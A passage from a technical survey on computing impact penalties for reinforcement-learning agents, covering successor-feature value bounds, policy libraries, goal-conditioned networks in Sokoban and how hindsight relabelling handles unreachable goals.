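| Warm cupboard | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lit cupboard | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the best policy for heat alone, the agent goes to the kitchen, or to the warm cupboard if it is already on the landing. If the agent does nothing for one step and then follows this policy, it reaches the kitchen after two steps. At γ = 0.99 it collects 0.99²/0.01 = 98.01 units of heat and no light, so ψ = (98.01, 0). If it jumps through the hatch first, ψ = (49.005, 0). For a reward of 0.6 × heat + 0.4 × light, this policy is worth 58.8 after doing nothing and 29.4 after jumping.

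### A lower bound from old policies

The optimal value is the highest value that any policy achieves, so it can't be lower than the value of a policy the program already has. For a library of policies π₁, …, π_n,

Q*_w(s, a) ≥ max over i of w · ψ^{π_i}(s, a).

The library policies don't have to be optimal for anything.

Barreto and colleagues also show how to combine old policies into a better one, a method they call generalised policy improvement. In each state, the agent scores every action by the best value that any library policy would achieve afterwards, and takes the action with the highest score. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every state. Switching to the most promising library policy can't make the agent worse off, and the agent can switch again at the next step.

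Suppose the policy library for the house contains only the best policies for heat and for light. Neither would enter the conservatory from the hall. If the agent did enter it, either policy would stay there and collect 79.2 units of each feature, for a score of 79.2 under the new reward. Entering the kitchen scores 59.4. The combined policy therefore chooses the conservatory, which is optimal.

Finding the combined policy's own value takes further computation. With an explicit model, one sweep starting from the library's lower bounds is enough here. It raises the lower bound for doing nothing from 58.8 to 0.99 × 79.2 = 78.4, which is the true optimal value.

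### An upper bound from convexity

The same formula also gives an upper bound. The optimal value is

Q*_w(s, a) = max over π of w · ψ^π(s, a).

For any one policy, ψ doesn't depend on the weights, so its value is a linear function of w. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore convex. Now suppose the new reward is a combination of solved rewards, w = α₁w₁ + … + α_nw_n, where none of the α_i is negative. Then

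Q*_w = max over π of Σ_i α_i (w_i · ψ^π) ≤ Σ_i α_i · (max over π of w_i · ψ^π) = Σ_i α_i Q*_{w_i}.

The left-hand side must use one policy for the whole combination, while the right-hand side may use a different policy for each part. The bound is tight if one policy is best for every part, and loose if the parts require incompatible behaviour.

*Policy Caches with Successor Features* (Nemecek and Parr, 2021) proves both this bound and the lower one, with terms for errors in the values. If several combinations of solved rewards give the same new reward, the paper uses a linear programme with one variable per solved reward and one equation per feature to find the combination with the lowest upper bound. Every valid combination gives a bound that holds in every state, so a program can use the lowest one for each state and action.

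With d features, we can solve 2d rewards, one for each feature and one for its negative. Any other reward that is linear in the features is then a nonnegative combination of solved ones, though the resulting bounds may be very loose. In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) derive two-sided bounds for a broad class of other ways to combine rewards. They suggest clipping value estimates to such bounds during training, which could also keep an AUP agent from acting on impossible values.

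### An interval for one AUP term

Suppose AUP uses 0.6 × heat + 0.4 × light as an auxiliary reward, and the program has solved only for heat and for light. The penalty term for jumping through the hatch is the difference between the optimal values of jumping and doing nothing under this reward.

| | Jump through the hatch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value for heat alone | 49.0 | 98.0 |
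| Optimal value for light alone | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| New reward: value of the heat policy | 29.4 | 58.8 |
| New reward: value of the light policy | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| New reward: lower bound | 29.4 | 58.8 |
| New reward: upper bound | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| New reward: true optimal value | 29.4 | 78.4 |

The drop in value is at least 58.8 − 49.0 = 9.8 and at most 98.0 − 29.4 = 68.6. The true penalty term, before scaling, is 49.0. Using only these bounds, a verifier with a limit of 5 could reject the jump, and one with a limit of 70 could approve it.

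Raising the lower bound for doing nothing to 78.4, as above, narrows the interval to between 29.4 and 68.6. More sweeps would also lower the upper bounds. But doing nothing leaves the agent in the hall, so each sweep lowers the upper bound there by only 1 per cent, and it takes 23 sweeps to bring it from 98.0 down to 78.4.

Solving one extra reward, 0.5 × heat + 0.5 × light, tightens the bounds much more. Its optimal values are 24.5 for jumping and 78.4 for doing nothing. The new reward is 0.8 times the extra reward plus 0.2 times heat, so its upper bounds fall to 0.8 × 24.5 + 0.2 × 49.0 = 29.4 and 0.8 × 78.4 + 0.2 × 98.0 = 82.3. The policy for the extra reward also goes to the conservatory, which raises the lower bound for doing nothing to 78.4. The penalty term must now lie between 49.0 and 52.9.

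### Rewards that don't fit the features

Another bound needs no features at all. If two rewards r and r′ never differ by more than δ at any step, the totals they give the same policy differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, and so

|Q*_r(s, a) − Q*_{r′}(s, a)| ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

Barreto and colleagues prove this bound as a step towards their main theorem. It is loose when the features fit the new reward. In the house, the new reward differs from the reward for heat by up to 0.4, so the bound puts the value of doing nothing between 58.0 and 138.0. When the new reward is a weighted average of two solved ones, this bound is never tighter than the bounds from the library and from convexity.

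It is useful for the part of a reward that the features leave out. Suppose the auxiliary reward also includes a bonus of 0.05 in some places, unrelated to heat or light. The bonus can add at most 0.05/0.01 = 5 to any value. With only heat and light solved, the upper bounds rise to 54.0 and 103.0, and the interval for the penalty term widens to [4.8, 73.6].

The independent random rewards that Turner and colleagues used in their gridworlds can't be built from a small set of features. In a large world, even the best combination of thirty such rewards would miss a thirty-first by nearly 0.5 in some state. At γ = 0.996, a reward error of 0.5 could put the value off by as much as 125 in either direction, which covers the whole range from 0 to 250. The thirty rewards could serve as their own features, but the program would still have to solve all thirty. Successor features save work only if the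 designer picks auxiliary rewards from a family with few features, such as one weight for each kind of object.

### The set of everything the agent can achieve

*Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) computes the successor features of all policies together. For each state, it forms the set of all achievable ψ, including those of policies that choose at random between others, which makes the set convex. The optimal value for a reward w is then the largest w · ψ over all ψ in the set.

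In the house, the achievable totals of heat and light after doing nothing for one step form a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (98, 0), (78.4, 78.4) and (0, 98). The policies for heat and for light reach (98, 0) and (0, 98), and the line between these corners lies inside the figure. These known points give the lower bound. The two optimal values show that neither total can exceed 98, so the figure lies inside a square, which gives the upper bound. Solving for the equal mixture adds the corner at (78.4, 78.4) and rules out 40 per cent of the area between the figure and the square.

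Brantley and colleagues compute these sets by a form of value iteration. For each action, they average the successors' sets, shrink the result by γ and shift it by the current features. They then take the smallest convex set that contains the results for all actions. An exact description can grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps ahead, so they keep only the furthest points in 50, 100 or 175 chosen directions. Their test problems were small:

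- the mountain-car problem, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, on a 12 × 12 mesh with nine features;
- an 18 × 18 gridworld with two features, in versions with full and partial observation.

The discount factor was 0.9. The error in directions they had not chosen never disappeared, although keeping more points reduced it.

One variant of the method gives sound lower bounds. It starts from a policy that is always available, such as doing nothing forever (AUP already requires a no-op), and replaces a stored point only with a better one. Every stored point then belongs to a real policy, so the approximate set never extends beyond the true one. The method doesn't provide upper bounds on its own.

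### Choosing which rewards to solve

A program can solve a few rewards at random, or it can look for the ones that would improve the library most. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, construct a library that contains an optimal policy for every reward whose weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Their algorithm works as follows in the house, with the agent starting in the hall:

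1. It solves for heat alone and for light alone, and finds the kitchen and studio policies.
2. It finds the weights at which the best library policy changes. Here this happens at equal weights.
3. It solves for those weights and finds the conservatory policy.
4. The best library policy now changes at two other points, where heat has a weight of 0.8 or 0.2. Solving for these gives no improvement, so the algorithm stops.

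These changeover points are called corner weights. Checking them is enough because the largest gap between the library and the optimum always occurs at one of them. After five solutions, three policies cover every mixture of heat and light. Alegre and colleagues use an upper bound to decide which corner to solve first, and prove that this bound equals the one from Nemecek and Parr's linear programme.

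| Problem | Size | Features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 10 × 11 grid | 2 | Complete library of ten policies after 13 rounds |
| Four Room | 13 × 13 grid with 12 objects | 3 | Nearly complete after a few rounds |
| Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm | Continuous | 4 | Reached its final performance after five rounds |

In Deep Sea Treasure, generalised policy improvement performed optimally for every weighting after three rounds. The Four Room world has up to 692,000 states, because each object may be present or already collected. There, the agent trained for a million steps on each policy.

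Alegre and colleagues prove optimality for an average over starting states, but an impact penalty requires values in every state. If every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, an exactly optimal average requires optimal values in every state. An approximate guarantee still allows large shortfalls in individual states. With 10,000 equally likely starting states, an average shortfall of 0.01 could come from a shortfall of 100 in one state. Covering every state may also require many more policies.

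In Nemecek and Parr's method, the agent receives rewards one at a time and checks whether its library of policies is good enough for each. It learns a new policy only if the gap between the upper and lower bounds, divided by the lower bound, exceeds a threshold. Nemecek and Parr tested the method on three problems.

- In a gridworld, the agent first solved 12 rewards, each for a different object, and then met 1,573 mixtures of them. With a threshold of 10 per cent, it could skip learning a new policy about two thirds of the time.
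- In a world with seven types of terrain and 128 generated rewards, a threshold of only 1 per cent reduced the number of stored policies by about a third.
- With a simulated arm, 12 initial rewards and 286 mixtures, the first policies were already close to optimal for the mixtures. The upper bounds were too loose to confirm this without solving more rewards.

A threshold of 10 per cent is too coarse for AUP. When optimal values are near 98, it allows a gap of almost 10, while a move the agent can undo in one more step changes those values by at most 1. The bounds would often fail to distinguish such a move from a harmful one.

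Barreto and colleagues give a guarantee that depends only on how close the new weights are to the nearest solved ones. The policy from generalised policy improvement falls short of the optimum by at most

(2/(1 − γ)) · (φ_max · min over j of ‖w − w_j‖ + ε),

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature vector and ε is the largest error in the library's values. For the mixture in the house, with only heat and light solved, this allows a loss of 128. No policy can collect more than 80 under that reward, so the guarantee is empty, and the actual loss is zero. The theorem is more useful for planning a library, because it shows that solving rewards on a fine enough grid of weights would cover all the rewards in between. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of features, however.

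In practice, the policies are much better than this guarantee suggests. Barreto and colleagues gave an agent 250 tasks in a row in a four-room world, with new random rewards for three classes of object in each task. With successor features, the agent's average return was more than twice that of another method that reuses old policies, which itself did about twice as well as ordinary Q-learning. In a simulated arm with 12 target positions, training on four targets also improved performance on the other eight. These results show how well the agent acts, but an agent can act well even when its value estimates are too inaccurate for a penalty.

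### Errors and changed dynamics

The bounds are sound only if the numbers in the library are exact or have proven error bounds. For the lower bound, Nemecek and Parr's theorem subtracts each policy's error from its value and takes the largest result. For the upper bound, it adds the weighted errors of the solved rewards. If the model is known, interval iteration can supply the proven bounds the theorem needs, which are lower bounds on the library policies' values under the new reward and upper bounds on the solved rewards' optimal values. For a neural network, the errors are unknown. Nemecek and Parr leave them out when their agent decides whether to learn a new policy, and suggest estimating them from sample runs.

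The solved rewards and the new one must also share the same transition probabilities. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extend Barreto and colleagues' loss theorem to tasks whose transition probabilities differ as well. Their bound has additional terms that vanish when the probabilities match. One is

2γ · φ_max · ‖w‖ · κ/(1 − γ)³,

where κ bounds the total difference between the next-state probabilities of the new task and those of the library task that differs most. At γ = 0.99, even κ = 0.01 makes this term nearly 200 times as large as φ_max · ‖w‖/(1 − γ), the highest value that such a reward could have. To say anything, the bound needs κ below about 0.00005.

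A learned version was tested in a 3 × 4 gridworld where moves sometimes slip sideways. After training on four combinations of slip probability and step cost, it predicted Q-values for unseen combinations with an average error of 0.063 and chose the optimal action in 93.6 per cent of states. A network that represented only changes in reward had an average error of 0.131 and chose the optimal action in 86.7 per cent of states. A version trained only on changes in slipping had the largest error, 0.263, but still chose the optimal action in 91.3 per cent of states. Such errors matter more for AUP, which subtracts the values themselves, than for an agent that only needs to choose good actions.

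### Visits and first arrivals

Successor features are a poor fit for relative reachability, which needs an indicator reward, and therefore a feature, for each state. Alegre and colleagues point out that the number of corner weights generally grows exponentially with the number of features, so building a complete library would be impractical. With 10,000 states, the state-to-state visit counts for one policy take up 800 megabytes, as much as the entire reachability table, and a library with one policy per target would take up 8 terabytes. Networks trained for all rewards at once avoid storing such a library, but their outputs are estimates.

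Successor features also measure the wrong quantity for reachability, because they count every discounted visit to a target rather than only the first arrival. Suppose one library policy is certain to pass through state y but never returns, and another reaches y half the time and then stays there. At γ = 0.99, ignoring travel time, their expected discounted visits are 1 and 50, so generalised policy improvement would select the second policy even though it is half as likely to reach y.

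Dividing by G(y, y) corrects this for a fixed policy, as it did with the matrix inverse. The divisor is 1 for the first policy and 100 for the second, which gives the right answers of 1 and 0.5. The highest corrected value in the library is a lower bound on reachability.

There is no similar correction for the upper bound. A nonnegative combination of indicator rewards can equal the indicator for y only if it uses no other state's indicator, so solving for other targets doesn't help. Ending the episode at y would make the reward count only the first arrival, but the transition probabilities would then differ between targets, and successor features require them to be the same.

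Larger targets can still provide an upper bound. An agent that reaches a cell has also reached the room containing it, so the room's reachability is at least that of every cell in it. One computation could therefore prove that every cell of a locked room is unreachable. If the agent can still enter the room, the computation would not show which cells have become unreachable.

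## Future tasks in Sokoban: a goal-conditioned network in place of the table

Successor features need a separate feature for every target, so even with them, relative reachability still needs a table of state pairs. A goal-conditioned value function can replace the table with a single learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates how well the agent can get from a given state to a given goal. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues used such a network for a reward closely related to relative reachability, and compared it with exact values in small gridworlds.

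### A reward for keeping future tasks possible

Suppose the designer will give the agent another task in the same world after the current one. Nobody knows which, so every state is equally likely to be the goal. The agent will earn 1 for reaching it, discounted by the time it takes, so the value of a future task with goal y is the reachability R(s; y). At each step of the current task, the agent receives an auxiliary reward of

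β · D · (1/|S|) · Σ_y R(s; y),

where β sets the importance of future tasks, and D is 1 − γ during the current task and 1 when it ends. If the average reachability stays at v, the discounted total of these rewards is βv however long the agent takes. A relative reachability penalty that applies in full at every step would keep adding up, which gives the agent a reason to hurry.

This reward alone encourages interference. In the sushi world, the agent takes the dish off the belt, because tasks involving the dish are possible only until the diner eats it. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this with an imaginary reference agent that starts from the baseline state b and heads for the same goal as the real agent, which starts from c. Whichever agent arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there. In a deterministic world, the value of goal y is then γ raised to the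 larger of the two step counts, or

min(R(c; y), R(b; y)) = R(b; y) − max(R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0).

For example, if y is three steps from c and one from b, the value at γ = 0.99 is 0.9703, which is 0.99 minus a loss of 0.0197. The average loss over all goals is exactly relative reachability. The remaining term depends only on b, which here is the state that would hold had the agent never acted, so the agent can't influence it. The new reward therefore creates the same incentives as relative reachability with that baseline, apart from the weighting by D. With the stepwise baseline, b would depend on the agent's earlier actions, and the agent could raise R(b; y) by interfering.

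Krakovna and colleagues also prefer the never-acted baseline because of delayed effects. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. With the stepwise baseline and an inaction rollout, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door. If the penalty instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to close the door. The same baseline can make an agent put a rescued vase back on the belt, but a task reward for every state with an intact vase would remove that incentive.

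The equivalence breaks down when outcomes are random. Suppose c and b are the same state, and an agent there has a 50% chance of reaching y. Relative reachability is then zero. The future-task formula treats the real and baseline agents' outcomes as independent, so the chance that both reach y is 25%, ignoring travel time. If the real agent interfered to make its own arrival certain, that value would double to 50%. Krakovna and colleagues would like to compare the two agents under the same random events. A simulator can do this by fixing its random seed, but it is unclear how to do it in the real world. A table of these joint values would also need an entry for every combination of current state, baseline state and goal, which is a trillion entries for 10,000 states.

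A later variant, from *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), adds the reward only when the task ends, so a program has to evaluate it less often. One of the paper's formulas contains the same minimum, with the starting state as the baseline. But the paper assumes that the agent already has the value functions, so the variant doesn't reduce the computation needed to find them.

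### Five numbers per state

*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed the type of network that Krakovna and colleagues use. One subnetwork converts the current state into a list of numbers, and another converts the goal into a list of the same length. The dot product z of the two lists determines the estimate. In the version for future tasks, each list has 5 numbers, each subnetwork has one hidden layer of 30 units, and a sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z into an estimate between 0 and 1.

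After each step, the program picks 10 goals at random from a store of 100 states the agent has visited. For each goal, it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards γ times the best estimate from the new state. When the agent enters a state that isn't in the store, that state replaces a random one in the store with probability 0.01.

The exact and learned versions both compute the auxiliary reward from a sample of 10 future tasks. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that an average over 10 random tasks is within 0.43 of the true average with 95 per cent confidence. Drawing new tasks at every step lets these errors average out during training, but a verifier couldn't rely on any single estimate.

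For a million states, two lists of 5 numbers per state make 10 million numbers, while the table has a trillion. Whether such short lists are enough depends on the world. In the earlier room with 20 vases, the undiscounted table has about a million rows, and no row is a weighted sum of the others, so dot products alone could reproduce it exactly only if each list had about a million numbers.

The sigmoid makes this much easier. Suppose the current state's list has a 1 for each broken vase and a 0 for each intact one, and the target's list has a −20 for each intact vase and a 0 for each broken one. One more entry in each list adds 10 to every dot product. Then z is 10 if the agent can reach the target, and −10 or less if the agent has already broken a vase that is intact in the target. The sigmoid turns these values into outputs above 0.9999 and below 0.0001, and each list needs only 21 numbers.

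Training may not find such a solution, and good behaviour is weak evidence that it has. In a gridworld with four rooms, Schaul and colleagues approximated the table of values with lists of different lengths. Short lists were enough for optimal policies, but the error in the values kept falling as the lists grew, so computing a penalty accurately may require longer lists.

Schaul and colleagues also trained a network on goals in three of the rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. The network scored 24 on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100. For worlds in which every move is reversible, they suggest using the same network for states and goals, which makes the value from x to y equal to the value from y to x. This shortcut can't be used for an impact penalty, because it would make mending a vase look as easy as breaking one.

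### Results in five gridworlds

The Sokoban levels contain two or three boxes and the same number of coins, and each coin gives a reward of 1. The quickest way to the coins is to push the boxes against walls, where the agent can't recover them. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't finish the task without doing something irreversible.

The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, or of interference with the dish in Sushi.

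| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Sokoban, 2 boxes | Sokoban, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks without baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
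| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method leaves no side effects wherever it runs, but a third box makes its table too large. In a room with 20 free cells, an agent, two identical boxes and two coins have up to 13,680 arrangements, and a table of all pairs of arrangements takes up about 1.5 gigabytes. Adding a third box and a third coin raises these figures to as many as 155,040 arrangements and about 192 gigabytes.

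The network handles both levels and takes 0.2 seconds per episode, or about 5.6 hours for a training run of 100,000 episodes. It prevents most of the damage, but side effects per box rise from 0.22 with one box to 0.27 with two and 0.35 with three.

The agents behind these averages probably differ widely. The results come from the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents no longer explore, and the Vase and Box worlds are deterministic. A trained agent would therefore tend to cause the side effect either every time or never. With 50 agents, the averages of 0.12 and 0.22 would result if 6 and 11 agents always caused it and the rest never did. That split would also produce the reported margins of error, 0.05 and 0.06. If so, a designer could find the bad agents in these small worlds by watching each one for a single episode.

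### An uneven comparison

The two versions differed in more than how they stored the values.

| | Exact | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Training episodes, Sokoban | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Training episodes, other worlds | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Agents trained | 10 | 50 |
| Task reward required when choosing β | All of it | At least 90 per cent |

The lower discount factor makes shortcuts more attractive, because a four-step detour reduces a coin's value by 19 per cent at γ = 0.95 but by only 4 per cent at γ = 0.99. The lower factor also makes distant losses smaller, since a goal 20 steps away has a reachability of 0.36 instead of 0.82. In Sokoban, the network also had a tenth as much training. Any of these could have caused some of the side effects.

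The rule for choosing β may have helped the network. For each version, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let the agent earn the required task reward. Allowing the agent to lose up to 10 per cent of that reward permits a higher β, which gives the agent a stronger incentive to avoid side effects.

The number of agents matters too. If the exact method had the network's failure rate of 12 per cent in Vase, there would still be a 28 per cent chance that all ten agents avoided the vase. The exact method's agents all learned the policy that value iteration identified as optimal, which is better evidence for the method. Running it with the network's settings would show how much of the gap comes from the approximation, at least with up to two boxes.

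### Outputs that never reach zero

The sigmoid is positive for every z, so the network can only output a small value for an unreachable state, not zero. Distant goals have small values as well. At γ = 0.95, a goal 90 steps away has a reachability of 0.01, so an output of 0.01 could mean that the goal is either far away or unreachable.

Estimates for unreachable goals also take a long time to get close to zero. Each update moves one estimate towards 0.95 times another estimate that should also be zero. Starting from 0.5, even exact updates would need 77 rounds to bring the estimates below 0.01. Training the network by gradient descent is slower still because the sigmoid flattens out near zero. With squared error, the gradient with respect to the sigmoid's input z is over a thousand times smaller at an output of 0.01 than at 0.5.

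An agent may behave well despite this, since an output of 0.01 instead of 0 changes the loss for that goal by only 0.01. But a verifier can't use the output to show that a goal is unreachable. Rounding small outputs down to zero wouldn't help, because the program would then treat distant goals as unreachable.

### Learning about every goal from every step

Krakovna and colleagues update only 10 goals per step, although each step contains information about every goal. Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, trace updating every goal to Kaelbling in 1993, when programs learned the values for each goal separately. The thirty auxiliary tables in the AUP gridworlds are also learned separately. With a network that takes the goal as an input, the computation grows in proportion to the number of goals.

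*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) moves the goal from the network's input to its output. The network takes only a state and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. When action a leads from s to s′, the program does the following.

1. It runs the network on s′ and finds the highest value over actions for each goal.
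2. It multiplies these values by γ to get a training target for each goal, and sets the target to 1 for any goal that the agent has just achieved.
3. It runs the network on s and compares the outputs for action a with the targets.
4. It adjusts the network once to reduce the squared errors for all goals together.

Suppose the agent picks up its first piece of wood, and the network's best value for later holding two pieces is 0.6. At γ = 0.99, this step sets the target for holding one piece to 1 and for holding two to 0.594, even if the agent was pursuing another goal. However, the program needs a fast way to check which goals the new state achieves.

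Matthews and colleagues tested the method in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, with 512 goals such as collecting coal or standing next to a cow. Updating all 512 was 34 per cent slower than updating one. Repeating each step once per goal, as a network with the goal as an input would require, was 264 times slower than the new method. The speed advantage is smaller for simulated robots with continuous actions, because each goal needs its own action when the program updates the policy. Needing a separate action for each goal reduced the speed by about 70 per cent.

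With 512 goals, the method achieved more of them than standard algorithms, including one that relabels failed attempts with goals the agent happened to achieve. In a simpler version of the game with 136 goals, it did worse than the relabeling algorithm. It also did worse on many easy goals in the full game, probably because the network divides its capacity among all the goals even when the agent is pursuing only one. Training a second network that takes the goal as an input, with the first network as its teacher, solved this problem and gave the best results in both versions.

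An impact penalty needs the values for all goals at once, so this design suits it. Two runs of the network, one on the baseline and one on the current state, would give every loss. But relative reachability has far more than 512 targets. With 10,000 states, 5 actions and a final hidden layer of 1,024 units (the size Matthews and colleagues used), the output layer alone would have 51 million weights, about half the number of entries in the table. With a million states, it would have 5.1 billion weights, compared with a trillion entries. Training on a random subset of the goals at each step may be enough, since the two-network version did about as well with 60 per cent of the goals as with all of them.

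Broader targets, each covering many states, would reduce the number of outputs. Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev (2018), in *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained an earlier network of this kind on Sokoban levels with one box. Each of its 100 goals was a box position on a ten-by-ten grid, regardless of where the agent ended up. The trained network pushed the box to its goal almost every time on levels that were not used in training. In the empty ten-by-ten room, averaging over these 100 goals instead of all 9,900 states gives the same undiscounted penalties as before.

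This advantage disappears quickly as boxes are added. Two identical boxes can be arranged in 4,950 ways on 100 cells, and three in 161,700. Pardo and colleagues left levels with several boxes for future work because of this growth.

### Whether all-goals learning gives a bound

None of these methods guarantees how close an output is to the true value. Matthews and colleagues had to add a sigmoid because their estimates often grew without limit, but the sigmoid only keeps the outputs between 0 and 1. Pardo and colleagues instead clip the estimates they use as training targets to the same range. Clipping can produce an exact zero, which they interpret as an unreachable goal, but any negative estimate becomes zero, even if the agent could reach the goal.

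A low value may also mean only that the agent hasn't learned to reach the goal. After a billion steps in Craftax, one of the two-network agents collected coal in 57 per cent of attempts, but its success rate was zero for more than half of the 512 goals, including making an iron pickaxe. If the estimates for such a goal are near zero in both the baseline and the current state, the agent can make the goal impossible and receive no penalty.

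The agent's actual successes give a statistical lower bound on reachability. If the agent reaches a goal from some state in 570 of 1,000 independent attempts, the undiscounted reachability is at least 0.52 with 99 per cent confidence. Failures give no upper bound, because another policy might succeed.

If the only upper bound on the baseline's values is 1, the interval rule puts the penalty at no more than 1 minus the average lower bound for the current state. To approve an action under a limit of 0.05, a verifier would therefore need evidence that the agent can still reach its targets with an average probability of at least 0.95. Even doing nothing would fail this test if the agent had never learned to reach most of the targets.

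## Goal-conditioned estimators that accept unreachable targets

The network in the Sokoban experiments learned from goals drawn at random from the agent's past, including goals the agent could no longer reach. Many other goal-conditioned agents learn from data with few such goals or none. Their estimates may be badly wrong for these goals even if they are accurate for every goal the agent can still reach. This matters because an impact penalty comes from the goals the agent can no longer reach.

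### Reusing failures as successes

An agent rewarded only for reaching its goal learns very little while it keeps missing. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes the net on the right. The same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it. The paper's method, hindsight relabelling, applies this idea.

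1. The agent pursues a goal for one episode, and the program stores every transition together with that goal.
2. The program picks another goal that the agent did achieve, such as the last state of the episode.
3. It stores every transition again with the new goal and recomputes the rewards.
4. It trains the network on both copies, using an off-policy method such as Q-learning.

This works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them.

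In one test, the state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent acting at random would practically never reach the goal. Deep Q-learning solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. But the agent can get from any pattern to any other, so this test can't show whether a network recognises an unreachable goal.

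### How unreachable goals go missing

*Hindsight Goal Ranking on Replay Buffer for Sparse Reward Environment* (2021) lists four ways to choose the new goal and reports that "future" works best.

| Strategy | New goal | Does it pair a broken-vase state with an intact-vase goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Final | Last state of the episode | No |
| Future | A random later state of the episode | No |
| Episode | Any state of the episode | Yes, from the same episode |
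| Random | Any state in the memory | Yes, from any episode |

With "future", every new goal is one the agent later reached. If the vase breaks after 10 of 20 steps, "episode" pairs a broken-vase state with an intact-vase goal about 24 per cent of the time, and "future" never does.

Even "episode" misses some unreachable targets. In the room with two vases, suppose the agent breaks only the first vase in one episode and only the second in another. Breaking the first makes the states "both intact" and "second broken" unreachable. "Episode" can supply training examples in which "both intact" is unreachable, but it never pairs "first broken" with "second broken", because they never occur in the same episode.

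Andrychowicz and colleagues also keep the original goals, so their data include failures. *SUN* (2026) points out that early in training the agent misses almost every goal it is given, and that relabelling is needed to add some successes. But a better policy could reach most of the missed goals. A failure helps an impact penalty only if the original goal happened to require an intact vase and the agent could no longer reach any state with the vase intact.

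Other methods never train on failures. The training rule in *VPFlow* (2026) counts the steps d that the agent took to get from a state to a relabelled goal, which corresponds to a reachability of γ^d. With 20-step episodes and γ = 0.95, the lowest value in the training data would be 0.36, so the data would not correct an estimate of 0.4 for an unreachable goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) finds the same gap in agents that learn by imitating their own relabelled episodes, and proposes adding feedback from the goals they missed.

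Contrastive methods train a network to distinguish goals that the agent later reached from random goals, which serve as negative examples (*Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, 2026). But the agent could have reached many of those random goals and didn't, so a low score may mean only that the agent seldom goes there.

Sometimes the theory also excludes irreversible change. *GCHR* (Lei, Yang et al., 2025) assumes that an agent can move between any two states that satisfy the same goal, and that both states give nearly the same access to other goals. If the goal is to stand at the door, the agent can satisfy it with the vase intact or broken, but it can't reach a state with an intact vase once the vase is broken. The assumption is reasonable for many navigation tasks, but it rules out the differences that an impact penalty measures.

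### Three classes of target

*Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an agent plans with such estimates. (A later version is called *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*.) In the paper's agents, a neural network called the generator generates states to aim for, and an estimator estimates how easily the agent can reach them.

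Their main test world, SwordShieldMonster, is a grid with lava traps that end the episode. The agent must collect a sword and a shield before it reaches a monster, and it can't put either item down. The states fall into four groups, depending on which items the agent holds. These groups have the same structure as the states of the two-vase room, with picking up an item in place of breaking a vase.

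| Class of target | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | A free cell a few steps away | The agent rejects it and takes a riskier route |
| A real state, but unreachable from here | A state without the sword, when the agent already holds it | The agent plans a route through it |
| Not a state the agent could ever be in | A grid with no agent on it, or an agent surrounded by lava | The agent pursues something impossible, perhaps at the expense of safety |

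In one example, an agent with both items plans to pass through a state where it has neither. No training example had shown that this state was unreachable, and the estimator rates it as close to everything, so it looks like a shortcut to the monster.

Zhao and colleagues call real but unreachable states "temporarily" unreachable, because the agent could reach them from some other starting point. For an impact penalty, once a vase is broken, this class includes every state in which the vase is intact, even if the damage is permanent.

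### A separate network to check feasibility

The remedy is an additional network, the feasibility evaluator, which estimates how many steps the agent's current policy would need to reach a target g. After a move from s to s′, the program updates the estimate by

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ achieves the target and infinite if the episode ends there without achieving it. If the target is unreachable, no successor ever has a count of 0, so the estimates keep rising.

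The network outputs the probability of reaching the target in each number of steps from 1 to 15, and the probability of taking longer or never reaching it. The agent can then reject a target it is unlikely to reach in time.

Zhao and colleagues stress that the evaluator needs both suitable data and a suitable update rule. The rule matters because ordinary updates lower the values of unreachable goals slowly, as in the Sokoban network. At γ = 0.99, a false value of 0.4 takes 368 rounds to drop below 0.01, and without discounting it may never fall. With the step-counting rule, each round moves all the probability for an unreachable goal to the next bin, so after 15 rounds it is all in the last bin.

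The training targets come from three sources:

- half are states from the same episode;
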